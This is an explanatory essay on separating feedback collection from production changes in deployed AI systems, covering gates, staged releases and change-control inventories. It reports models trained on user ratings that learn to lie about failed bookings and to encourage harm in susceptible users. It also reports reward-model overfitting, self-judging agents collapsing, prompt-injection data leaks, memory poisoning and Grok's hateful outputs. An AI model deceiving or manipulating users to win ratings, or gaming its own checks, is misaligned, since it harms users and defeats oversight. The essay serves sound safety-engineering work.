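# Why continuous-improvement loops for deployed AI must separate feedback collection from production model changes

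## What an improvement loop is, and what has to be kept apart

An improvement loop is an organisation's routine for turning records of how its AI system is used into changes to that system. These records are called feedback. Feedback can be explicit, such as a star rating or a correction from a member of staff, or implicit, such as when a user keeps a draft without editing it or a customer asks the same question twice. The version in service is the exact combination of model, prompts (the written instructions the model receives), tools and settings that users reach at a given moment.

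Feedback can change the version in service in two ways. In a direct loop, it alters that version without any check. In a separated loop, it is used to make a candidate, a changed version that does not yet serve anyone. The candidate replaces the version in service only after it passes a gate, a decision point where a test or a person can stop it.

A hypothetical customer-support assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month, or about 33,000 a day, and can issue refunds. If an update makes it grant one undue refund in every thousand conversations, the shop pays about 33 undue refunds a day until somebody notices. Several companies run similar assistants and have published how they update them. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles complaints and refunds in seven regions for the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. *Self-evolving Agentic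 Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) covers the professional network's support agent, and *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) covers five agents at the bank Nubank.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a customer tells the assistant that her order never arrived. The assistant refunds her without looking up the delivery, and she gives the conversation five stars. If it had checked, it would have found the order marked as delivered, and the shop's rules would have required it to ask more questions.

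The system logs the conversation, and the log is only useful later if it shows which version of the system produced the conversation. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety and security in AI agents, calls for logging at least the versions of the model, prompt, tool code and policy, along with every tool call, its arguments, the permission check and the result.

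Next, a person or a system has to interpret the record. The five-star rating in this case rewards a mistake. Jiang and colleagues distrust ratings too, because most customers don't leave one, and those who do are also judging the courier, the refund policy and the food. At Meituan, a separate AI model reviews conversations around the clock, confirms failures against evidence and sorts them by cause. Failures caused by the agent's own model are used for training. Engineers fix the rest, because a model trained on the effects of a broken lookup tool may learn to work around the tool.

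Then the team builds a candidate. Meituan's pipeline cuts each failed conversation off at the first wrong decision, adds a verified repair, and trains the model on the result. The latest round used 280 repairs. LinkedIn's candidates are new prompts and retrieval settings, and a search program creates the prompts by combining and mutating the better ones. Nubank's domain experts edit separately versioned pieces of the prompt.

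Testing runs the candidate and the version in service on the same cases. Meituan uses 559 conversations in which the customer and the order system are simulated. A refund counts only if the order system executed it, whatever the agent told the customer. If the results are good enough, the candidate is approved by a person or under a fixed rule.

Operators usually release a new version in stages. In a shadow run, the candidate receives real inputs but users never see its answers. In a canary release, a small share of users gets it first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, which for the refund assistant is about 1,700 to 6,700 conversations. The operator keeps monitoring after that and, if the metrics worsen, returns users to the earlier version (a rollback). The new version's logs become input for the next turn of the loop.

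Live comparison matters because offline test results may not match customer satisfaction. Meituan's first retrained version raised the combined test score from 93.29 to 94.39, but it went from 4.6 to 8.0 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in satisfaction while the two models served different customers over the same period. There were few ratings in those weeks, so the wider gap may be noise. The team still kept the in-house model on part of the traffic, so it evidently used the live comparison more as information than as a requirement the model had to meet.

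### The two designs in symbols

Let vₜ be the version in service during turn t, Fₜ the feedback from that turn, and U the update procedure, whatever it is. The direct loop is one line:

vₜ₊₁ = U(vₜ, Fₜ)

The separated loop uses the same U for a smaller job. It produces a candidate cₜ, and a gate G compares the candidate with the version in service on evidence Eₜ that played no part in training:

cₜ = U(vₜ, Fₜ)

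vₜ₊₁ = cₜ if G(cₜ, vₜ; Eₜ) = 1, and vₜ₊₁ = vₜ otherwise

The second case is the important one. When a check fails, users stay where they were.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research, describes a direct loop. The model acts on the user's side, extracts lessons from the records of its actions, and trains on those lessons on a server. Each round ends by transferring the updated model back to the user's side. The researchers scored the rounds on held-out game maps, and the scores rose, but a low score would not have stopped the transfer. They also used the model from the final training step without choosing among intermediate versions. They tested the loop on two text games, where a bad update could lose a game but not anyone's money.

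Jiang and colleagues describe the separated form almost exactly as above. Their gate requires a combined test score at least equal to that of the deployed version, a live comparison with GPT-5.4, and a person's approval. *CoTrace* (2026), which covers agents that work in a computer terminal, has a "promote" step structured the same way. If a candidate fails, the procedure can collect new records and try again.

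One of Meituan's experiments illustrates what U can produce unsupervised. The team started from its fourth retrained version and trained it on one set of repairs by three methods. The first trained the model to imitate the repaired replies. The resulting candidate issued tool calls without stopping, and the team rejected it after a trial on a single case. The second was preference training, which pushes a model towards the repaired reply and away from its original one. That candidate handed customers to a human in the first turn and passed 15.1% of the simulated cases, against 95.17% for the version it started from. In the third, the model learned from a copy of itself that could see the diagnosis and the repair, and only this method produced a candidate fit to deploy.

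A direct loop would have deployed all three candidates to customers. The preference-trained candidate would also have passed G if G had checked only errors. Its rate of confirmed errors was 1.88%, lower than its predecessor's 4.11%, because an agent that hands every customer over makes few decisions that could be wrong. Gates do sometimes pass bad candidates, as OpenAI's did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

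### Three separations that are easy to confuse

The word "separate" covers three different arrangements here, and a loop can have any of them without the others.

If feedback records are kept apart from training, somebody can decide what a five-star rating shows before a model is trained on it. SE-ML's *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines*, an entry in a catalogue of machine-learning practices, places automatic checks at this point to test whether a record is complete, whether it is a duplicate, and whether its label agrees with those of similar records. Only records that pass go on to annotation or retraining.

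An improvement loop can keep the candidate separate from the version in service, whereas a direct loop has only one version. At LinkedIn, prompts and retrieval settings are versioned files. A new file goes live only after regression checks and a staged rollout, and the serving system can return to the previous file. The regression checks look for anything that the version in service does well and the candidate does worse.

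Finally, a loop can keep its training data separate from its test data. A candidate trained on 280 repaired complaints should do well on those complaints, so its score on them is little guide to how it will handle the rest of the million. Jiang and colleagues therefore take the training set from logged failures and the test set from the company's current written procedures. *Regimes* (2026) holds back a set of questions that its update procedure may not optimise on, and promotes a candidate only if the score on that set does not fall.

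Fresh data for judging updates matters most when feedback reveals one kind of error but hides another. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) studies an agent that runs credit checks. Analysts review every case the agent flags but only 5% of those it clears, so they catch its false alarms but not most of its misses. If the same visible errors were used both to guide updates and to evaluate them, an agent that flagged fewer and fewer cases would appear to improve each time.

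Dong and colleagues' loop trains the model on a server that never touches the user's environment, but this doesn't separate training from deployment, because the trained model goes straight back into use. A firm that reviews its feedback carefully and then retrains its live model overnight has the same gap. A firm that builds a separate candidate model but tests it on the complaints it was trained on has a different gap, because its test data isn't separate from its training data.

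### Ways of learning

U can stand for several kinds of learning. Most of them change a model's weights, the numbers inside it that training sets.

- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.
- Periodic retraining means training again on a schedule, or once enough new data has come in, with the model fixed between rounds.
- Reinforcement learning from feedback converts feedback into a reward signal, a number that training pushes the model to increase. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), for instance, trains agents on users' replies and the results of tool calls.
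- Online learning updates a system while it is in use, after each interaction or each small batch.
- Learning through stored memory leaves the weights alone. The system writes lessons down as text and looks them up when a similar case arrives.

*What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) describes a small real-world case of online learning. Over 12 days and more than 1,400 encounters with the public, a robot chose among six combinations of speaking speed and wordiness and shifted towards those that had earned reward. The risk was low because only the robot's speaking style could change. The researchers tried three rewards: a user's rating, a properly closed conversation, and a conversation of at least two turns. Each led the robot to a different mix of styles.

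Stored memory causes the most confusion, because people assume that a system that isn't retrained doesn't change. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested stored memory on 97 simulated banking tasks. After each attempt, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and wrote itself a rule. Single-attempt success rose to 1.6 times the baseline, and to 2.6 times when the agent was also shown the correct solution after a failure. The feedback was never wrong, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. They list "a fresh evaluation and safety cycle for every update" among the drawbacks of changing weights.

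But a shared rule can change behaviour as much as new weights can. If the refund assistant stores "when a customer says the order never came, refund at once", it will handle that complaint differently for every later customer. Tablan and colleagues hold back anything the agent tries to write to the store mid-conversation, to keep confident mistakes out, and automatic filters screen each contribution afterwards. However, the filters check the entry without testing the assistant that will read it. Wang and colleagues are stricter and let lasting knowledge into LinkedIn's agent only as a versioned and evaluated file. On that view, shared memory is part of the deployed version, so changes to it should have to pass the gate.

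Learning directly from live feedback is easier to defend when it can change only a small part of the system. In *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026), live feedback updates a statistical record for one user, a fixed rule limits which actions are available, and the rest of the agent stays the same.

### From software releases to language models

The separated loop is older than language models and comes from software practice. *MLOps Challenges in Multi-Organization Setup* (2021) describes DevOps, the merger of software development with operations, as a set of practices for getting feedback on each code change sooner without losing quality. An automated pipeline carries the change from code to delivery. The paper warns that this does not mean software goes into production without operator supervision.

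Unlike a conventional program, which behaves the same until somebody edits it, a machine-learning model can get worse without being edited because the data it receives keeps changing. Google Cloud's *MLOps* describes such models as ones that "decay". Machine-learning operations, or MLOps, therefore adopted continuous integration and continuous delivery from software and added continuous training, which *Machine Learning Operations* (2024) defines as automatic retraining where needed. Tests also had to cover the data and the trained model as well as the code.

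Language-model products made changes even easier. A team can alter an assistant's behaviour by rewriting one sentence of a prompt, without a training run or new code, and the edit can look too small to test. Wang and colleagues report that even small upstream changes can cause invented answers, outdated guidance or broken tool calls. Their system, like Nubank's, applies to prompts the release process that software teams developed for code.

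### Separation does not mean slowness

The notation does not specify how long G takes or who runs it. LinkedIn's loop usually runs weekly, and one cycle takes hours to days. Meituan deployed six versions in 11 weeks, and a person approved each one. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described a cycle of about five hours.

Not every step needs a human. Google Cloud's *Build a pipeline for continuous model training* describes a pipeline in which new rows in a database trigger training. The pipeline then adds the resulting model to a registry, evaluates it and sends an email. Every gate in *Regimes* is code: a static check of the proposed change, a run in an isolated environment, a score on the questions the procedure may optimise on, and a score on the held-back set. A company might let rules like these approve a change to a greeting but still want a person to approve any change that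 affects refunds.

The comparison is still necessary when updates are frequent. *Sports Agent* (2026) scored 30 successive versions of a deployed data-analysis agent on one fixed test set. The fitted trend rose, and the last version came within half a point of the best, but scores fluctuated from version to version. If a loop releases every version, its users also get the ones that perform worse than the version before.

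## Why feedback should not change a live model directly

Feedback helps operators find where a system fails, and several teams have used it to build better models. But some feedback rewards the wrong behaviour, and when feedback changes a live model directly, there is no check to catch what the model learns from it. The next round of feedback then responds to the changed model's outputs, so a fault can reinforce itself.

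### A good rating can reward a bad answer

Feedback records how someone reacted, and the operator uses it as a proxy for whether the system did its job. The customer who gave five stars for an unchecked refund was mostly reacting to getting the money. If the shop trains its assistant to earn more five-star ratings, the assistant could learn to check fewer deliveries.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar gap in real use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users let the assistant make moral judgements and personal decisions for them. In some, the assistant confirmed a user's story of persecution. In others, it wrote all of a user's romantic messages, including the emojis, and told them when to send each one. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than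 one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they studied. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this harm got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

The ratings can't show how the same people would have rated a more restrained answer, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may want to defer. A loop that trained on thumbs-ups would still count these conversations as successes. Replacing users with a learned judge may not help much, because on artificial prompts, a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes chose the more disempowering one.

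The proxy can also fail because training pushes too hard on it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta can't train directly on engagement, so it trains reward models to score replies and then trains the chat model to get high scores. For version 12, the reward model built on user traffic scored the new replies higher in more than 70% of comparisons, but real engagement fell. A second reward model, built on internal conversations, gave sharply different results. The team concluded that version 12 had overfitted, meaning it had learned the quirks of the scoring data. The team now treats a win rate above 65% in these comparisons as a warning and aims for about 60%.

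Meta's team also trained predictors for five user reactions, including emojis and whether the user kept talking. It kept two of the predictors and used them only to select training examples. Nie and colleagues consider the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on the recommender system of the Chinese video app Kuaishou, is more favourable to direct signals, arguing that users' own behaviour is harder to game than a learned reward model. In A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions, training on user signals raised time in the app by 0.299%, against 0.269% for the reward model. But the number of accounts followed rose 7.3% with the reward model and only 2.0% with user signals. The better signal depends on what the company wants, and the company needed a live comparison to learn how the two differed.

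### Learning to manipulate the few

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) went further and repeatedly trained a model on ratings. The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After each round of training, the new model talked to the simulated users again, and their ratings became the next training set.

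In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the tool's output and tended to react badly when told of an error. Within a few rounds, the model was claiming that the booking had gone through or suggesting that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In a therapy setting, some users gave high ratings when the assistant encouraged drug use, violence or theft, and the model learned to do so.

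The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise them from details in the conversation and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

An average over all users would hide this. If 2% of the refund assistant's customers were susceptible, about 34 of the 1,700 conversations in a one-day canary release would show the problem, and a reviewer who read 100 at random would expect to see two.

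Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from training. This worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting it mostly replaced the lie with a subtler tactic, talking users out of the trip. Scores on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language often didn't change, and they could even improve when the training data included safety examples.

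This is a problem for the separated loop as well as the direct one. A gate based on those benchmarks could have approved the manipulative model. So could a gate based on the training reward, because the researchers chose the version with the highest reward for their evaluation, expecting that a developer would choose it too. A gate needs to test for the behaviour that the feedback might have encouraged, with the kind of user who might have encouraged it.

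The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made those users reward harm. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. The newer work by Sharma and colleagues includes ratings from real people but doesn't train a model on them. It makes the 2024 experiment's premise more believable, but the targeting remains untested outside simulation.

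### The model shapes the data it later learns from

Suppose a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default. The bank charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative because they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. When the bank retrains the model on its loan records, those records reflect both its borrowers and the effects of the previous model.

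They write repeated retraining as follows:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, and D(θ) is the distribution of data when a model with those settings is in use. The loss ℓ measures prediction error, and E is the average. In each round, the bank picks the settings that would have done best on data the previous model helped produce. This is a direct loop with a particular choice of U.

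Perdomo and colleagues prove that the process settles down if

ε < γ/β

The first quantity, ε, measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If the model's settings move by some distance, the data move by at most ε times that distance. The other two describe the loss. β limits how fast its slope can change as the data or the settings change, and γ is the least amount by which it curves upwards around its lowest point. If εβ/γ is below 1, there is a single stable point, where retraining the model on its own data returns the same model. Each retraining multiplies the model's distance from that point by at most εβ/γ, so the model approaches it. If εβ/γ is 1 or more, retraining can fail to ever settle.

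One such case from their proof is simple enough to work by hand. Say the refund assistant also offers a small goodwill credit, and it is trained to predict the credit that will satisfy a complaining customer. Customers would accept 1 dollar if they knew nothing about other people's credits. But they do hear about them, and every dollar the assistant currently offers adds e dollars to what they hold out for. Retraining then sets the next offer to what customers now want:

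next = 1 + e × current

For this loss β and γ are equal, so the condition is just e < 1. Starting from an offer of zero, the credit develops like this:

| Retrainings | Offer when e = 0.5 | Offer when e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 25.96 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 186.69 |

With e = 0.5, the offer settles at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 dollars. With e = 1.2, it grows without limit, although the training procedure is the same. At the boundary, e = 1, it rises by a dollar every round.

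A stable point isn't always the best one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on a known feature and partly on the model's own forecast. If both effects have a strength of 0.2, their formulas put the stable forecast at 0.25 and the one with the lowest error at 0.33. The stronger forecast has the lower error because it pushes the coin further from 50:50, making the coin easier to predict. Retraining can also alternate forever between two bad models when the data change abruptly at a threshold, even though a better setting lies between them.

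The theorem shows that the strength of users' response to a model can determine whether retraining corrects the model or diverges. It can't show that a language-model product is safe, because the proof requires a strongly convex loss, which language models don't have, and operators rarely know how strongly users respond to their model.

Later work has found ways to make convergence easier. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the condition loosens when the model doesn't affect some of the data. If half of the complaining customers had never heard of anyone else's credit, an e of 1.2 would have the effect of 0.6, and the offer would settle at 2.50 dollars. This is one reason to keep collecting some data the live model can't influence. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) add data from earlier rounds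 of retraining, and their method converges on a broader class of problems.

A gate that checks only prediction error would not stop the runaway credit. In every round the candidate is better than the live version at predicting what customers currently want, so the gate would approve all 20 updates. To stop them, the shop would need to check something outside the loop, such as the average cost of a complaint.

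### Small errors compound

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports the longest direct test of these problems. The experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. A model attempted 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A "judge", which could be a rule or another model, decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. Overnight, training on those attempts changed a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The model started the next day with the new adapter, whatever its quality, because there was no gate.

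Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated "lives", some of them for a year. Most took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a request. An exam of 50 tasks that the agent never trained on gave a score from 0 to 100, and the untrained 0.6-billion model scored about 13. In the first experiment, five judges supplied the lessons for 14 days:

| What decided which attempts became lessons | Mean exam score on day 14 |
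|---|---|
| The true outcome of the purchase | 63.2 |
| The kind of reaction the user gave, read without error by a fixed rule | 41.6 |
| The model's own judgement | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's words | 23.1 |
| No learning | 14.2 |

Models that judged their own work learned about as fast as the others at first, and averaged 55 after a week. But by day 14, each of the nine self-judged lives that finished scored lower than it had on day 7.

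Kongsilp then followed five self-judging models that also received the user's words for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6, were back near their starting level by day 14, and finished the year at an average of 5, with three at zero. A single model that learned from true outcomes scored 61 on the last day. Three alternative adapter designs didn't prevent the decline.

The skill that models gained or lost in training was almost entirely the ability to finish a purchase. The untrained model bought something on 19% of the exam tasks and ran out of steps on most of the rest. Models trained on true outcomes bought something on 99% of the tasks. The collapsed models did so on only 4%, because they had trained on attempts in which they bought nothing.

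#### Polite customers

A separate model that reads the user's reaction might seem a better judge than the agent itself. Kongsilp built three versions of such a model and kept each one fixed during a life so that the agent's training couldn't alter it. The second version read the reactions of users who behaved more like people: some complained, some left without a word, and some gave up politely.

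One user asked for loafers in size 6.5, got nothing, and left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reader gave that reaction the top score, with a confidence of 0.92. On the first night, three of the five lives in this experiment each learned from one, two or three polite give-ups like this. Their exam scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next morning and never recovered. The other two lives reached 55 and 57.

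The collapse reinforced itself because an agent that has stopped buying produces only failed attempts, so any later lesson is another failure. In the three collapsed lives, 96–100% of all lessons were failed attempts.

The third reader first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. But better reading can't reveal a failure that the customer doesn't know about. In τ²-bench, a customer-service test, the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer never sees. Customers sincerely thanked the agent after failed tasks, the reader correctly recognised their thanks, and 80% of the resulting lessons were failures. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks that the larger models completed fell from 23% to 4%. The smaller models' share fell only from 21% to 15%,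 perhaps because they learned from fewer conversations.

The refund customer is in the same position, because she can't see whether the assistant looked up the delivery.

#### What predicted the outcome

Across 97 of the two-week WebShop lives, the share of failed attempts among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final exam score (−1 would mean that more failures always went with a lower score). Kongsilp warns that the figure is partly circular, since a collapsed agent can only produce failures. Differences between judges also explain much of the correlation. It drops to −0.61 without the lives that learned from true outcomes, and among self-judging models the share of failures hardly distinguished good lives from bad ones.

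The first night is better evidence, because every life started from about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop lives that used one of the three readers, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven finished at 3 or below. Only one of the other thirteen finished below 28, and it had never learned from anything. These lives had at most six lessons on the first night, so a single bad lesson could make up most of the training.

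### When learning from reactions worked

The same experiments also contain the best evidence for letting feedback change a live model directly. The fixed rule in the table counted only clear praise as success, and its users knew whether the purchase was right. It accepted between zero and seven lessons per life, none of them failures, and three of its five lives reached 54–61. The first reader, whose users spoke plainly, did almost as well, with four of its five lives at 34–59 on day 14. These loops had no gate, and most of their lives improved on very few lessons.

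With the third reader and the more realistic users, four of five lives scored 53–60 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes. The fifth learned from one exchange on the first night in which the user politely gave up, and its score fell to zero. So learning from clear verdicts by informed users can work well, at least for two weeks. By day 60, however, the four successful lives had fallen to between 9 and 22, although failures made up no more than 10% of what they had learned.

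Even perfect feedback did not guarantee a better model. On τ²-bench, the larger models that learned only from verified successes fell from 23% to 13% overall. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, where they succeeded most often. Their airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but their score on telecom tasks, which they never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. This group had only three lives, and the exams were small. Even so, a team whose feedback records are all correct can release a regression in an area the feedback doesn't cover.

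*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a more selective method, which splits each message into parts and determines what each part implies for the original task. Every valid answer needs a factual correction, so the correction changes the model's default behaviour. A request for a kitchen analogy is a preference that may suit some later tasks, and the model learns nothing from a request for an unrelated poem. The paper reports strong results on two benchmarks of learning from feedback. The method trains on stored conversations, so a team could adopt it and still test the resulting model before release.

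### Would a gate have stopped the decline?

Kongsilp ran no lives with a gate, so we can only infer whether one would have helped. The inference is easy for the sudden collapses, because the exam each morning already showed a score of 3 or less, whereas the untrained model had scored about 13. A rule that kept the old adapter whenever the new one scored clearly worse would very likely have rejected those updates.

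The slow declines would have been harder to catch. Self-judging models lost about 4 points a night in their second week, and the third reader's four good lives lost less than 1 point a night between day 14 and day 60. On an exam of 50 tasks, losses of that size can look like noise, so a gate that compared each adapter only with the previous night's could have approved most of them. Rejecting an adapter would have kept users on a better version while somebody looked for the cause, but it would not have improved the judge, which would have gone on accepting the same kinds of attempts.

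The experiments have other limits. One author did the work, at a company that owns the released code. The users were all simulated, and larger models may judge their own work better. In WebShop, the agent also got a second try after a failure when the judge was anything other than the true outcome. This added a different kind of training, so the judge may not explain the whole gap. The third reader's instructions included an example almost identical to the loafers conversation, so its good results over the fortnight with the same simulated users are less surprising. The experiments show that an ungated loop can fail in these ways, but not how often a commercial one would.

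### One update reaches every user

In Kongsilp's design, each agent serves one person, so a bad overnight update ruins only that person's assistant. A company usually runs one shared model, so a bad update changes the answers everybody gets.

A shared model learns from far more conversations, which gives it some protection against random errors in feedback. One polite give-up among 33,000 conversations a day should hardly matter. But many feedback errors are biased in the same direction. If most customers who receive an undue refund are pleased with it, a larger sample only makes the wrong lesson look more certain. A large volume of conversations may not protect the model from hostile users either. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary accounts was enough to spread false information through a model's answers.

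A staged release limits the damage a fault can do before anyone notices it. If the shop takes a day to notice a faulty update, a direct loop will have exposed all of that day's conversations to it, while a 5% canary release will have exposed only 5% of them. However, a rare fault may take longer to show up in the smaller group.

### Finding the change that caused a fault

Suppose a shop's unwarranted refunds start to rise after 30 nightly model updates. If the shop saved every version, it can rerun a failing conversation on the middle version to see which half of the month contains the fault, then repeat the test within that half. About five tests will find the first bad version. The shop can't do this search if each update overwrote the previous version.

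This search assumes that one update did the damage. No single night's update caused the late decline in Kongsilp's experiments, and its cause remains unknown even though the logs recorded every attempt and every lesson. A shortage of lessons may have caused it. Testing that would take another controlled run, in which a model learned from true outcomes but received only two lessons a day.

In a live product, the users and the business change too. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common among the Claude conversations that users rated, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released two new models. They don't attribute the increase to the models, because different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.

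Meta separated these effects by comparing each new version with the existing one on randomly chosen groups of users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions it tested after launch increased engagement. Outside events affected both groups alike, so the difference could be attributed to the version. The long-run growth in engagement had no such comparison group, and Nie and colleagues say model updates don't fully explain it.

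Even a controlled comparison can attribute a result only to a whole version, which may contain several changes. Version 12 of Meta's model used far more emojis than earlier versions. The team responded by changing its instructions to annotators and the mix of training data, and by keeping later versions under the new limit on reward-model scores. Emoji use fell and engagement recovered, but because the team made these changes together, it's impossible to tell from the results which one was responsible.

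## Deciding which parts may change, and which the system may not change itself

An operator has to know everything that could have changed to trace a fault to its cause, and in an AI product that includes much more than the model. Change control, the rules on who may propose, test, approve, record and reverse a change, therefore starts with an inventory of the system's parts. For each part, the operator writes down who or what may alter it and how to tell which version is in use.

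Critical components, which determine whether the system is working safely, need tighter limits than the rest of the system. They include tests, reward code, permissions and monitors. An operator can let an AI system help improve its own answers, but if the system can also edit the test that scores them, a higher score may only mean that the test got easier.

### An inventory for the refund assistant

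The table applies this to the refund assistant. The "update procedure" is U, and any change made "as a candidate" still has to pass the gate. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Part | In the refund assistant | Who or what may write to it | Version record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's trained numbers | The update procedure, as a candidate; the supplier, if the shop rents the model | Dated model name, or fingerprint of the weights |
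| System prompt | Standing instructions on tone and refunds | Staff or the update procedure, as a candidate | Numbered file, plus the full text the model received |
| Retrieval sources | Help pages and refund policy | The policy team | Dated copy of the documents |
| Memory | Notes on one customer, and lessons for all customers | The live assistant, for one customer's notes; the update procedure, as a candidate, for shared lessons | List of entries, each with its origin and expiry date |
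| Tools | Code that looks up deliveries and pays refunds | Engineers, or an AI coder with an engineer's approval | Version number in the code repository |
| Workflow | The order of steps, such as lookup before refund | Staff or the update procedure, as a candidate | Numbered file |
| Routing | Rules that send a case to a cheap model, a strong model or a person | Staff only for refund cases; otherwise also the update procedure, as a candidate | Numbered file, plus the route each conversation took |
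| Safety filters | Blocks on fraud and abuse | Safety staff only | Numbered file and fingerprint |
| Reward code | The formula that turns feedback into a reward signal | Named engineers only | Version number in a separate repository |
| Test sets | Complaints with known correct outcomes | The test team only; the update procedure can't read them either | Numbered set and fingerprint |
| Thresholds | Pass marks, and the largest refund the assistant can pay alone | Named managers only | Signed and dated entry |
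| Permissions | The accounts, data and payments the assistant can reach | Security staff only | Dated access list |
| Logs | Conversations, tool calls and results | The logging service, which can add entries but not alter them | Time-stamped entries with fingerprints |

From safety filters down, every row is a critical component, and the update procedure can't write to any of them.

Some of the other rows matter more for safety than they seem to. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for weighing the costs and risks of deployed language models, describes routing as a safety policy because it decides which requests get a stronger model, more evidence or a human. It also notes that a system short of computing capacity may shorten its context or switch off a checking step. If the refund assistant skips the delivery lookup on busy days, its behaviour has changed even though nobody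 edited a prompt. The settings that control behaviour under load therefore belong in the workflow row.

The table also separates explaining refunds from issuing them. Abbas and colleagues suggest that a support assistant could draft the explanation but need a separate check before issuing the refund. A bad prompt edit could then produce a misleading message but couldn't send money by itself.

Qi and colleagues recommend least privilege for tools, meaning that each tool gets only the access its job requires. One of their examples is EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a specially written email to make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. A similar attack could target an assistant's memory. If the refund assistant reads customers' messages and can store lessons that apply to everyone, a customer may be able to plant a lesson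 with a cleverly worded message. For this reason, under the rules in the table, the live assistant may write notes about one customer but not lessons for all of them. Abbas and colleagues want memory to have its own rules on writing, retrieval, expiry and deletion, and a record of each entry's source.

### Grok's prompt changes in May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. It failed badly twice in 2025, and xAI blamed Grok's instructions both times.

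At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or the new name of a streaming service. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by sending it a photo from a dog show and asking "is this true?", it answered with a discussion of attacks on white farmers (Newsday, 2025).

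xAI fixed the bot that day and published an explanation late on Thursday. The company said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of its internal policies. Newsday attributes the change to an employee, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that xAI did not say who had made it.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes. The company's statement, which Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes, says that this process "was circumvented". So xAI had a rule for prompts, but its write permissions let somebody get around it. Something similar had happened in February, when a change told Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said at the time that an employee had made that change without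 asking anyone to confirm it.

The company announced three remedies in May, according to IT-Online. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

The second incident came less than eight weeks later. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot brought back a set of retired instructions. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

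xAI experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to three passages: a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a request for an engaging, humanlike reply. According to xAI, these led Grok to reinforce hateful posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

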